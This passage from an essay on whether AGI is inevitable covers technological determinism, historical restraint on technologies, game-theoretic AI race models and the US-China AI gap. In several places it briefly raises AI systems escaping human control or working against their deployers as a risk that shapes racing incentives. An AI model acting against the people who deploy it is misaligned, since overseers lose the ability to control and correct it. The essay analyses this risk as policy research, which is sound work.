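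Isolated societies are a poor model for AI companies, which read the same papers and hire from the same pool of researchers. When two of them build similar systems, one may have copied the other.

A determinist could say that the wheel did reach Mexico eventually. Drago calls this kind of answer unfalsifiable, because no delay can disprove the claim that every useful technology will arrive eventually. A better answer is that the Aztecs, who had not developed Spanish technology on their own, lost to people who had it. The Spanish brought wheeled transport to Mexico and conquered the Aztec capital within about two years, with a great deal of help from smallpox and local allies.

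### Older arguments about machines and history

Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx, who wrote that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill gives you the industrial capitalist. The economist Robert Heilbroner revived the debate in 1967 with "Do Machines Make History?". He separated the question of whether technology develops in a fixed order from whether it determines what a society is like.

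He gave a qualified yes to the question about order. He cited simultaneous inventions, the rarity of great leaps ahead of existing knowledge, and people's ability to predict roughly what will come next. He attributed the order to limits on what people know and what their industries can make. James Watt's steam engine, for example, needed a cylinder that metalworkers had only just learned to bore accurately.

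Sociologists who study the social construction of technology start from the choices that fixed-course histories of technology leave out. In 1984 Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the bicycle as an example. Young men liked the early high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and daring, while many other people thought it too dangerous to ride. Manufacturers tried many designs before the modern one, with two wheels of similar size, became standard. That design now looks like the natural endpoint partly because people tell the story knowing that it won.

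This is good evidence that people influence the form of a technology, but weaker evidence that they can decide whether it exists, since all those arguments still resulted in a bicycle.

The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in 1977 that people often adjust their goals to suit the machines they already have. If he is right, technology can seem to run by itself partly because people have stopped asking what they want it for.

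Military technology is a harder test, because a country that refuses a weapon may face an enemy that has it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, draws on the historian Alex Roland, who argues that not even military technologies are inevitable. Roland compares a new technology to a door. People choose whether to open it, by inventing something, and whether to walk through, by using the invention. But if one country uses a new weapon, others may feel they no longer have much choice.

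### Competition between societies

In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe used that pressure as a general explanation of technological determinism. He treats determinism as a family of claims that differ over how far technology develops on its own and how far it shapes society. He argues that determinists and their critics can both be right at different scales. A historian who studies one factory will find managers and engineers arguing over what to build, but someone who compares whole societies over centuries may find that most such arguments made little difference.

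Dafoe calls his mechanism military-economic adaptationism. It works a little like natural selection:

- Societies differ in the technologies they adopt and in how they organise themselves around them.
- Some of these combinations produce more wealth or military power than others.
- The more powerful societies conquer, outgrow or put pressure on the rest, some of which copy them to survive.
- After enough time, most of the societies that remain have adopted the powerful technologies.

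This is the strongest form of determinism because it needs so few assumptions. It doesn't require technology to have a will or direction of its own, each problem to have only one good solution, or most people to want the technology. A society can freely choose to do without a technology, but that choice won't last if a stronger neighbour overrules it. This also explains why the Aztecs could do without carts for centuries and then lose the option almost at once.

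It depends on several conditions, though. Rival societies must exist with no authority above them that can enforce a common rule, and at least one of them must develop the technology. The technology must also make the society that adopts it more powerful, quickly enough to matter before the others can respond.

A simple calculation shows how much the size of the advantage matters. Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One adopts a technology and grows by 5% a year, while the other declines it and grows by 2%. After ten years the adopter's economy is only about a third larger, and the other country may well accept that. If the technology raises growth to 30% a year instead, the adopter's economy is about eleven times as large after ten years. Few governments would accept that gap if they thought the adopter was hostile.

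Barnett and colleagues use much the same reasoning to claim that people always develop technologies with quick and overwhelming advantages. Their main example is nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to limit them. They also mention Catholic monarchies that tried to control printing, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, and American attempts to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s.

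In the last three cases, governments were trying to stop people from spreading or using something that already existed. Their failures are reasonable evidence that a government would struggle to contain AGI once a company had built it, but much weaker evidence that governments couldn't prevent anyone from building it. Nuclear weapons are a better example, because the United States built the first ones partly out of fear that Germany would build them first. But that was during a world war, when the conditions for Dafoe's mechanism were as strong as they ever are.

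Barnett and colleagues set aside apparent counterexamples such as nuclear power and human cloning, because nuclear power has good substitutes and cloning would take decades to bring benefits. Drago complains that their claim that technologies appear almost spontaneously now covers only those with a decisive advantage. He suspects that they judge whether an advantage is decisive by whether people adopted the technology, so any technology people declined counts as lacking one.

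That would make the claim circular, but a determinist can avoid this by estimating the advantage before the outcome is known. The estimate could include how much a technology would add to a country's output or military strength, how soon, and what substitutes exist. Barnett and colleagues give no such measure, and a few examples they picked themselves can't replace it.

AGI may well meet such a test. A country whose firms could copy skilled workers at will would probably grow much faster than one whose firms couldn't. But this is a forecast, and it assumes the country stays in control of its AI systems. If a system worked against the people who deployed it, or if nobody could tell whether it would, adopting it first might be a disadvantage. A determinist can reply that a government might still build the system because it believed in the advantage. That is possible, but the cause would then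 be a mistaken belief, which better evidence might correct.

Competition also favours powerful societies, whether or not they are good to live in. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Matthew Barnett gave a roughly one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence level within twenty years. A state could grow richer and stronger while that happened, and competitors would still feel pressure to copy it. The argument from competition doesn't support the claim by Barnett and colleagues that we should be glad full automation is coming.

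Heilbroner limited his own determinism in a way that fits Dafoe's conditions well. He thought determinism was mainly a problem of a particular period, when markets had freed technical change but the institutions that might guide it were still rudimentary. On this view, how much choice people have about technology depends partly on the institutions they build.

### Delay and different routes

In *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize, Keller accepts much of the theory. He calls himself a technodeterminist, meaning he thinks one can predict a good deal about a society from how it produces things. For example, he thinks farming with ploughs made societies more patriarchal than farming with hoes, because ploughing rewards physical strength. This is also why he worries about AI. He sees little reason to expect governments to treat their citizens well if they no longer depend on their labour.

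Keller objects to the comparison with a stream. Water does tend to run downhill, but much of it is in lakes and glaciers, and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. Likewise, the Amish still live without much modern technology, despite the incentives to adopt it.

A determinist can fairly reply that the Amish live inside a powerful country that protects them, and that their choice doesn't stop anyone else from using tractors. To prevent AGI, people would have to stop everyone from building it, which is much harder than abstaining. But Keller's point about time still holds, because a delay of several centuries would amount to prevention for everyone now alive. Barnett and colleagues accept that delay is possible but don't say how long it could last.

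Keller also argues that how an outcome comes about matters even when the outcome is inevitable. He thinks Britain was bound to lose its empire because it was too small to keep running it. The United States broke away quickly, while Canada and Australia gained independence slowly and peacefully. Independence in India came with millions of people displaced and hundreds of thousands dead, and the country still has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours. A determinist about AGI could accept all of this, but could then no longer claim that the only real choice is whether to hasten AGI or wait for it.

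Single decisions can also matter a great deal. In September 1983 Soviet warning systems reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. If he had reported an attack, a nuclear war might have followed and set technology back by generations. That possibility is hard to reconcile with a claim about what will happen regardless of people's choices, though determinists can treat such a setback as a rare interruption.

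One of Drago's objections is weaker. He notes that Marx wrote a pamphlet to encourage a revolution he thought was guaranteed, and that Mechanize is hiring engineers to build a future it calls inevitable. If they truly believed it, he says, they wouldn't need to do anything. Chrysippus had already answered this in his reply to the idle argument, where he argued that an event may be certain only because people will work for it. Barnett and colleagues also say they want full automation sooner, and wanting to hurry something is consistent with believing it would happen anyway.

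### Rival views of history

Fisher and Severini argue that disputes like this one depend less on technical knowledge of AI than on people's views of history. They divide the participants into transformationalists, who expect AI to transform society, and sceptics, who don't. In their account, everyone in the debate has to answer three questions, whether openly or not:

- Can people build a non-biological intelligence, and would they recognise it if they did?
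- Over what period can anyone make sensible predictions about technology?
- Will innovation speed up, stay steady or slow down?

Fisher and Severini think the answer to the last question depends on the balance between innovations and bottlenecks, the obstacles that hold up further progress. If innovations help later innovation more quickly than new bottlenecks appear, growth accelerates towards a singularity, but if bottlenecks grow faster, progress stagnates. Economists have some evidence for the second case. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity halves roughly every thirteen years, so society has to spend more and more to make the same progress.

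Ray Kurzweil sees exponential growth in the history of technology. Theodore Modis, a critic whose data Kurzweil used, sees in the same data the middle of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. The two curves look almost identical until the levelling begins. Modis's method has also failed. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to the growth of the internet and expected use to level off at around 72% of people, but in the United States it has since passed 90%.

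Fisher and Severini are right that no one can determine whether history has a direction through expertise in machine learning. But they go too far in suggesting that these questions may never have full answers. A forecast with a date can be checked once the date has passed, as Henry Adams's was, and engineers are already learning a good deal about what machines can do.

Fisher and Severini also describe how determinism about AI could be self-fulfilling. By 1993, Vernor Vinge had added competition to his reasons for expecting superintelligence, arguing that people would do anything to get such an advantage first. Fisher and Severini reply that this pressure acts on people who already believe AGI is coming. If AGI does become inevitable, they write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors have come to believe it is.

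## Technologies that societies have held back

If people always develop technologies that offer large advantages, they should rarely hold back valuable ones. In *Let’s think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, lists about ten areas where she guesses that concern about safety or ethics has drastically slowed progress. They include nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food and human cloning. She also mentions vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of them from the 1970s to the 2000s.

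The strep A example is weaker than it looks. There was still no licensed vaccine more than a decade after the ban ended, so the ban can't have been the only obstacle. But Grace also points out that valuable inventions can go undeveloped for a long time even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She infers that economic forces are weaker than people usually think.

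AI Impacts later studied such cases more closely. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for situations in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly affect other people. The researchers brainstormed candidates, asked others for suggestions and chose promising ones to investigate. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough values for the three they finished:

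- **Geoengineering**, which would cool the planet artificially, could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Scientists and environmental groups have blocked the experiments it needs.
- **Nuclear power** could save some countries $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
- **Vaccine challenge trials**, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, could have saved 100,000 to a million lives during the covid pandemic. Ethics boards and medical norms stood in the way.

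In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts found that social norms are powerful when regulation backs them, and that a few prominent scientists can have a lot of influence early on. In 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke a taboo on geoengineering research, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Korzekwa also found that regulators are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good.

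His main doubt is about who was tempted. Society would have gained a great deal from an earlier covid vaccine, but Pfizer might not have earned much more by selling it two months sooner. AI companies expect to keep much of the value they create, so they are probably more tempted than Pfizer was.

### Cloned and edited babies

In 1996 Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. They got one lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs. Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys by a similar method, but nobody has shown that they cloned a person. The company Clonaid claimed to have done so in 2002 but never let anyone test the child's DNA.

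National governments made most of the decisions to give up human reproductive cloning. Britain banned it in 2001, and many other countries have similar laws. In 2005, the United Nations could agree only on a non-binding declaration. No international inspectors check compliance, which depends on national oversight of fertility clinics and on doctors' fear of losing their careers. As far as anyone can tell, these measures have prevented human reproductive cloning for thirty years.

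Barnett and colleagues seem right that cloning pays off too slowly to be much of a test of restraint. If a government had cloned its best scientists in 2000, the clones would now be in their mid-twenties and just starting their careers. Cloning is also still dangerous and unreliable, so the temptation to use it was never very large. The case does show that countries with different cultures can refuse the same technology without a binding treaty, but not that they would refuse one that paid off within a year.

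Heritable genome editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that the resulting person can pass on. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with an edited genome was born later. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019. China later made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo.

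The other scientists, who held back, gave up a possible way to remove inherited diseases from a family. The loss was fairly small, because most couples at risk can already have doctors screen their embryos. Oversight failed to catch He in advance. His team had forged ethics documents, according to the court, and the public learned of the experiment only after the twins were born. His punishment then helped delay a repeat, but the delay may not last. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive announced about $30 million in funding to study whether embryo editing can be safe.

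### Biological and nuclear weapons

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons. The convention has no inspectors, but a state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

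The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, many of them for Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more from a scientist who defected in 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

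The convention thus failed to restrain the country with the largest programme. Many other states gave up biological weapons, but they may have lost little by doing so. Nixon's advisers doubted that a country with nuclear weapons needed biological ones, and Grace says that biological weapons may not be useful.

Barnett and colleagues prefer nuclear weapons as a test because such weapons are certainly useful. Nine states have them. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 programmes that states undertook or considered. If the nine are part of that count, about three-quarters of these states have no nuclear weapons now. The count includes states that only considered a programme, so it exaggerates how many were close to a bomb. Borretti recalls that Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all once wanted nuclear weapons. South Africa went further, building six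 bombs and dismantling them around 1990.

These governments decided for themselves, often under pressure from the superpowers. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and to let international inspectors check their nuclear material. Inspectors missed much of Iraq's secret programme before the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea expelled inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

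Restraint did not stop nuclear weapons from being built, but it slowed their spread. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s. Some governments, such as those of Japan and West Germany, could rely on American nuclear weapons for protection instead of building their own. They had this substitute even though, as Barnett and colleagues rightly say, no conventional weapon can replace a nuclear one.

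### Nuclear power in the United States

The United States almost stopped building nuclear power plants without ever banning them. Local protesters defeated a planned plant at Bodega Bay in California in the early 1960s, and national campaigns grew out of such protests. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then kept tightening safety rules, sometimes while plants were under construction. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Of the reactors begun since 1978, only two, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, were finished or nearly finished by 2023.

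AI Impacts estimates that if better rules made nuclear electricity $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal, and it replaced coal for a fifth of American electricity (about 800 million megawatt-hours a year), the saving would be $16 billion a year. Cleaner air would also prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year. If nuclear power replaced natural gas instead, it would save little money directly and prevent about 2,000 early deaths a year.

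The estimate largely supports the reply by Barnett and colleagues that nuclear power has good substitutes. Americans spend about $400 billion a year on electricity, and even the saving from replacing coal is only about 4% of that. The deaths are a much larger loss, but the victims can't tell which power station made them ill, so the deaths create little pressure to build reactors.

Some critics deny that this was restraint. In Utility Dive, the energy analyst Amory Lovins argues that nuclear electricity costs more than its competitors. But regulation contributed to that cost, and South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American price. Italy is a clearer example of a political choice. Its voters rejected nuclear power in a 1987 referendum after the Chernobyl disaster, and it had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new reactors, but 94% of voters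 rejected them in 2011.

In the United States, the result was a long delay in building new nuclear plants, while old ones kept supplying about a fifth of the country's electricity. AI may help end that delay. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* argues that AI companies' demand for power is driving a nuclear revival, and that the supposed race with China has become a pretext for discarding safety limits.

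### Mirror-image bacteria

Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life mostly uses one form of each. Proteins, for example, consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems might not recognise it, and the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it.

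Biologists used to think making mirror bacteria was a good idea. DeMarco's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* describes a 2018 workshop at which the American National Science Foundation asked synthetic biologists for new projects. John Glass, who was there, recalls that of the 80 or 90 people in the room, "not one of us thought this was a bad idea". Mirror bacteria could have mass-produced drugs that last longer in the body. Researchers estimated making the bacteria would take 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars.

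In December 2024 a group of prominent scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror life and published a 299-page technical report on the dangers. Several of them had previously seen creating it as a long-term goal. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that scientific advisers to the UN Secretary-General called the risks "extraordinarily high" in March 2026 and that UNESCO's bioethics committee has asked for a global moratorium. In July 2026 the United States prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms.

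No binding global ban exists, and many of the funding rules don't cover privately funded work. Scientists also haven't agreed on where research should stop, since work on useful mirror molecules also brings a mirror bacterium closer. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* says there is no established mechanism for deciding which research to restrict and which to monitor. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, but it was at least a decade away when the scientists gave their warning, so restraint has hardly been tested.

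Giving up mirror organisms also demanded little of most biologists, who could continue to work on mirror molecules. Giving up established research is harder. In *More tedium to call out*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson criticises two scientists who oppose mirror organisms but have defended gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. He thinks their own criteria rule out both. As with gain-of-function research, many people have already built careers on AI.

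### Attempts that failed

Barnett and colleagues cite Catholic monarchs' attempt to control printing as one of their examples of failure. Francis I of France banned printing altogether in January 1535 but backed down within weeks. Censorship didn't stop Protestantism from spreading across Europe, though Spain and Italy, where censorship was strict, remained Catholic.

Britain restricted exports of textile machinery from the 1770s and for decades also banned skilled workers from emigrating. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left for America in 1789 after memorizing the designs and helped set up a mill in Rhode Island. Parliament repealed the ban on machinery exports in 1843, by which time other countries had industries of their own.

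The American government treated strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. After Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP in 1991 and it spread abroad over the internet, officials investigated him for three years but never charged him. In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper Chip, which would have encrypted phone calls while giving officials a way to decode them. Few people wanted it, and the plan had collapsed by 1996.

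In each case one person could carry or copy the technology, and at least one country had an interest in receiving it. A trained AI model is a file that people can copy too, so the same could happen to AGI once a company had built it. But training a frontier model takes a great deal of equipment, which nobody can carry in their head or send over the internet.

### What the record leaves out

Maas argues that we underestimate how often states have shown restraint, because the weapons they built are better known than those they abandoned. Few people have heard of the physicist Edward Teller's unbuilt bomb, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked.

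But people who search for examples of restraint can easily find too many. AI Impacts chose its cases because they looked promising, so we can't use them to estimate how often people resist a valuable technology. Motives are also hard to establish. Maas suggests that American drivers gave up electric cars in the early twentieth century because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but poor batteries are at least as good an explanation.

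Restraint can also end. Maas's 2022 list includes two weapons that the United States gave up, nuclear-powered cruise missiles and the space-based missile interceptors planned under Brilliant Pebbles. Russia had already announced a nuclear-powered cruise missile in 2018, and in 2025 the American government ordered new work on space-based interceptors.

Even thirty years without a cloned baby is limited evidence that the restraint will last. If the restraint had a 2% chance of failing each year, it would still have about a 55% chance of lasting thirty years (0.98^30). With a 0.2% yearly chance of failing, that figure rises to about 94%. The record so far is reasonably consistent with both rates, but a cloned baby in the next century would be likely only at the higher one.

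### Conditions that favour restraint

The cases suggest that five conditions make restraint easier. A technology is easier to give up when it has good substitutes, and less tempting when its benefits are slow to arrive or doubtful. It also helps if there are few producers to persuade or police, if their facilities are easy to see, and if people in rival countries fear the same outcome.

AGI does badly on the first two. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which favours building the capacity for a global halt, concedes that past cases often involved modest short-term benefits, whereas AI will probably be extremely useful before people need to stop developing it. *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* contrasts AI with nuclear power, arguing that a company can train and deploy an AI system within a year and perhaps recover its costs a few years later, which makes it harder to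 win political support for strict rules. Maas adds that some abandoned technologies had no profitable uses during their development, while AI has many.

Grace has a good reply to the point about doubtful benefits. If a superintelligence would probably destroy the people who built it, it is worthless to them, and they have no underlying economic incentive to build it. They might still build it by mistake, or because they disagree about the danger. Her argument therefore depends on how confident people are that such a system would be uncontrollable.

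AGI is easier to restrain in some respects because there are few frontier developers and they need large data centres. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that governments gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored sites. But AI Impacts notes that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine, whereas a nuclear power station is obvious early in its construction.

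Shared fear is the hardest condition to judge. Grace reported in 2022 that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys gave AI a 5% to 10% chance of destroying humanity. That is a lot of fear by the standards of most industries, but the field hasn't stopped. Mirror biologists changed their minds within about six years of the 2018 workshop, so opinion can shift quickly, though they had much less to lose than AI researchers do.

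| Condition | Past example | Why AGI may meet it | Why AGI may not meet it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good substitutes | Coal and gas instead of nuclear power | Specialised AI tools could provide some of the benefits | Tools that need human workers can't match full automation | Mostly no |
| Slow or doubtful benefits | Human cloning | An uncontrollable system could ruin its builders | Companies can profit from each step towards AGI | Disputed, leaning no |
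| Few producers | Nuclear weapons | Few companies can afford to train frontier models | Costs may fall and knowledge may spread | Yes, for now |
| Visible facilities | Nuclear power stations | Large data centres are hard to hide | Dangerous training can look like ordinary computing | Partly |
| Shared fear | Mirror bacteria | Many AI researchers take extinction seriously | Others expect great benefits, and many worried people continue to build | Disputed |

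These scores don't add up to a probability, because the list comes from a handful of cases and one condition can matter more than all the others. The Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, was easy to hide in laboratories that looked civilian, and the convention had no inspectors.

How much restraint is enough also depends on the technology. AI Impacts notes that two nuclear power stations are about twice as risky as one, so restricting most of them removes most of the danger. But a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. Limiting nuclear weapons to nine states was a considerable achievement, but the same result for AGI would mean nine states had built it. Partial restraint could still do a lot to reduce harms that grow with the number of systems in use, such as job losses.

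## Whether competition forces everyone to build

Many people who would like AI development to slow down think it can't, because others would carry on. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears in conversations about AI safety. According to this argument, America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't do so unless China also slows down, which China won't do.

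The argument describes a race in which each developer or state goes faster than it would like because it fears that others will build AGI first. Even if the argument is right about America acting alone, it doesn't follow that America and China couldn't stop together. Whether China slows down may also depend on what America does, since Chinese leaders can make the same argument about America.

A law can relieve the same pressure among companies, but a race between states is harder to restrain because no higher authority can impose a law on both America and China.

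### Two countries and a risk of disaster

Suppose two countries each choose whether to race to AGI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 5. If one races alone, it gets 10 and the other gets −5. If both race, each has an even chance of 10 or −5, which averages 2.5. But if either country races, there is a probability d of a disaster that leaves both with −50 instead. These payoffs are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

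A country that races while its rival holds back has an expected payoff of 10(1 − d) − 50d, or 10 − 60d. If it also held back, it would get 5. Racing is therefore better only if d is below 1/12, or about 8%.

| What the two countries do | Payoff if d = 5% | Payoff if d = 10% | Payoff if d = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| This country races alone | 7 | 4 | −2 |
| Both race | −0.1 | −2.8 | −8 |
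| This country holds back alone | −7.3 | −9.5 | −14 |

If the danger is 5%, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and end up with −0.1, when they could have had 5 if neither had raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If the danger is 10% or 20%, a country that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual racing is also stable, because a country that holds back while its rival races bears the risk of disaster without any chance of winning. This is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to cooperate only if it expects the other to.

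The greater the danger, the less a country needs to trust its rival before holding back. With these payoffs, a country should hold back at a danger of 10% only if it is at least 87% sure that its rival will too. At 50% it needs to be only 13% sure. At 20% it needs to be 46% sure, but this rises to 77% if its government thinks that losing the race would be as bad as the disaster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning that officials who think this way might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

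Governments act on what they believe about the danger, so one overconfident government is enough to start a race that the other considers a terrible idea. Suppose one government thinks the danger is 2% and the other thinks it is 20%. The optimistic one will race whatever its rival does. The pessimistic one can work this out and will race too, because racing gives it −8 and holding back gives it −14.

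Borretti answers the claim that China will build superintelligence if the West doesn't. He argues that if we can understand why building it would be catastrophic, China can too, and neither side has an interest in destroying itself. This is a good reason to think the two countries might be in a trust dilemma. But each would also have to know that the other had understood the danger, and people within each country still disagree about how large it is.

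The example assumes that a second racer adds no danger. That is probably too optimistic, because two hurried projects offer more chances for a mistake than one. If a second racer raised the danger from 10% to more than about 23%, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

### What a race does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much care competing teams would take. Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 to 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, so precautions slow a team down. The AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams.

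Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, it adds ε to the risk of disaster. The expected gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

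If μ and enmity (e) are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If enmity falls to 0.5 and μ stays at 1, the chance with two teams drops to zero.

In the model, disaster becomes more likely when teams know more about their capabilities. A team has a reason to take risks if it knows it is weak, or if it leads and sees a rival close behind. If each team knows its own capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% with two teams and from 80% to 83% with five. When skill counts for more (μ = 2), two fully hostile teams take no risks when they know nothing about capabilities, but the chance of disaster is 33% if each knows its own capability and 42% if each knows both.

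More teams usually mean more danger, but they can mean less when teams know only their own capabilities. In that case only the weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team has to race, so it can't show whether AGI is inevitable. But it shows that a race can be very dangerous even if every team would prefer safety, and that reducing hostility between teams lowers the danger even if none of them drops out.

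### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) treat holding back as an option for states. The case for an American race to superintelligence assumes that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous for the state that does it.

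China and Russia would see an American project that could neutralise their nuclear weapons as a threat to their existence, and might attack its data centres before it succeeded. Secrecy offers little protection, because America's rivals will keep up if their spies can steal the research and will have more reason to attack if they can't.

A system that could defeat the strongest armies would also threaten its builders if they lost control of it. It would probably have to improve extremely fast to gain such an advantage before anyone could respond, and that would leave little time to work out how to control it. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have as great an advantage over other Americans as over foreigners. Katzke and Futerman think this could end the liberal democracy that the race was meant to protect.

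They conclude that states face a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then cooperate if it thinks the other is more than 11% likely to do so. The threshold in the example above was 87%, so the result depends heavily on the payoffs one assumes.

Another of their examples shows how a state could decide to build something it fears. Suppose America sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't, which it considers just as bad. America then builds, because 10% is less than 20%. But if an agreement with reliable verification reduced the 20% to 5%, the same reasoning would lead it not to build.

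The argument works well against people who want a race for military reasons, because it starts from their premises, but it is less effective against a government that wants AGI mainly for economic growth. Katzke and Futerman accept that if AI's benefits spread gradually, no state gains a sudden decisive advantage. The danger of war is then much lower, but countries and companies still compete. Some rulers may also see concentrated power as a benefit of winning.

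*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for how far ahead one competitor is. It assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe for a state that races and none for one that pauses, then varies how bad the catastrophe would be. If states think it would be bad enough, both pause without needing to trust each other. If they think it would be much less bad, both race, especially when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, there are cases where both would pause if they trusted each other, and cases where the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

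Many Americans fear that last possibility in China's case. A joint pause is easier when the reward for winning is smaller and when there is more doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited now but growing as more people worry about losing control.

### Who could carry on

Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries. Very few of these could reach today's frontier, where progress costs hundreds of billions of dollars, as Borretti pointed out. All the serious contenders are in America and China, so an agreement between two governments could cover everyone who is close to building AGI.

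China's position also depends a good deal on what America allows. According to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, Chinese companies get nearly a quarter of their computing power by renting it abroad and another fifth from smuggled chips. New American rules have made renting much harder, and Nvidia can now track where its chips are.

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance probably have large stockpiles of chips and can pay for more from other businesses. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai don't make a profit and must keep releasing new models to raise money. Mint reports that stalling therefore threatens their survival. Chinese firms may find new middlemen, and DeepSeek has trained powerful models with far less compute than its American rivals. Still, Americans can slow down China, the competitor they say would go on without them.

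The small number of contenders may grow. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A deal between America and China would then no longer be enough.

### How far behind China is

In May 2025, Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* put Chinese models three to six months behind American ones. In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimated the gap at six to seven months. Its estimate relies mainly on Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress and finds an average lag of about seven months.

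These figures probably understate the American lead, because Epoch counts from the day a company releases a model. OpenAI and Anthropic often hold their best models for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to account for this, which would make the lead about nine months.

Chinese researchers also disagree about the gap, and some have given conflicting views of it. In June 2026 Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's model Fable in early 2027. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai (also called Zhipu), replied that it "won't take that long". But eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports his warning that the gap may be widening, because American companies have many models they haven't released.

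Chinese developers publish most of their models as open weights, files that anyone can download and run, so the best open-weight models are probably about as far behind the frontier as China's best models. If so, an ability that appears in a released American model becomes available to anyone with enough chips roughly seven months later. A halt in America wouldn't remove the open-weight models people already have.

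### What an American slowdown would do

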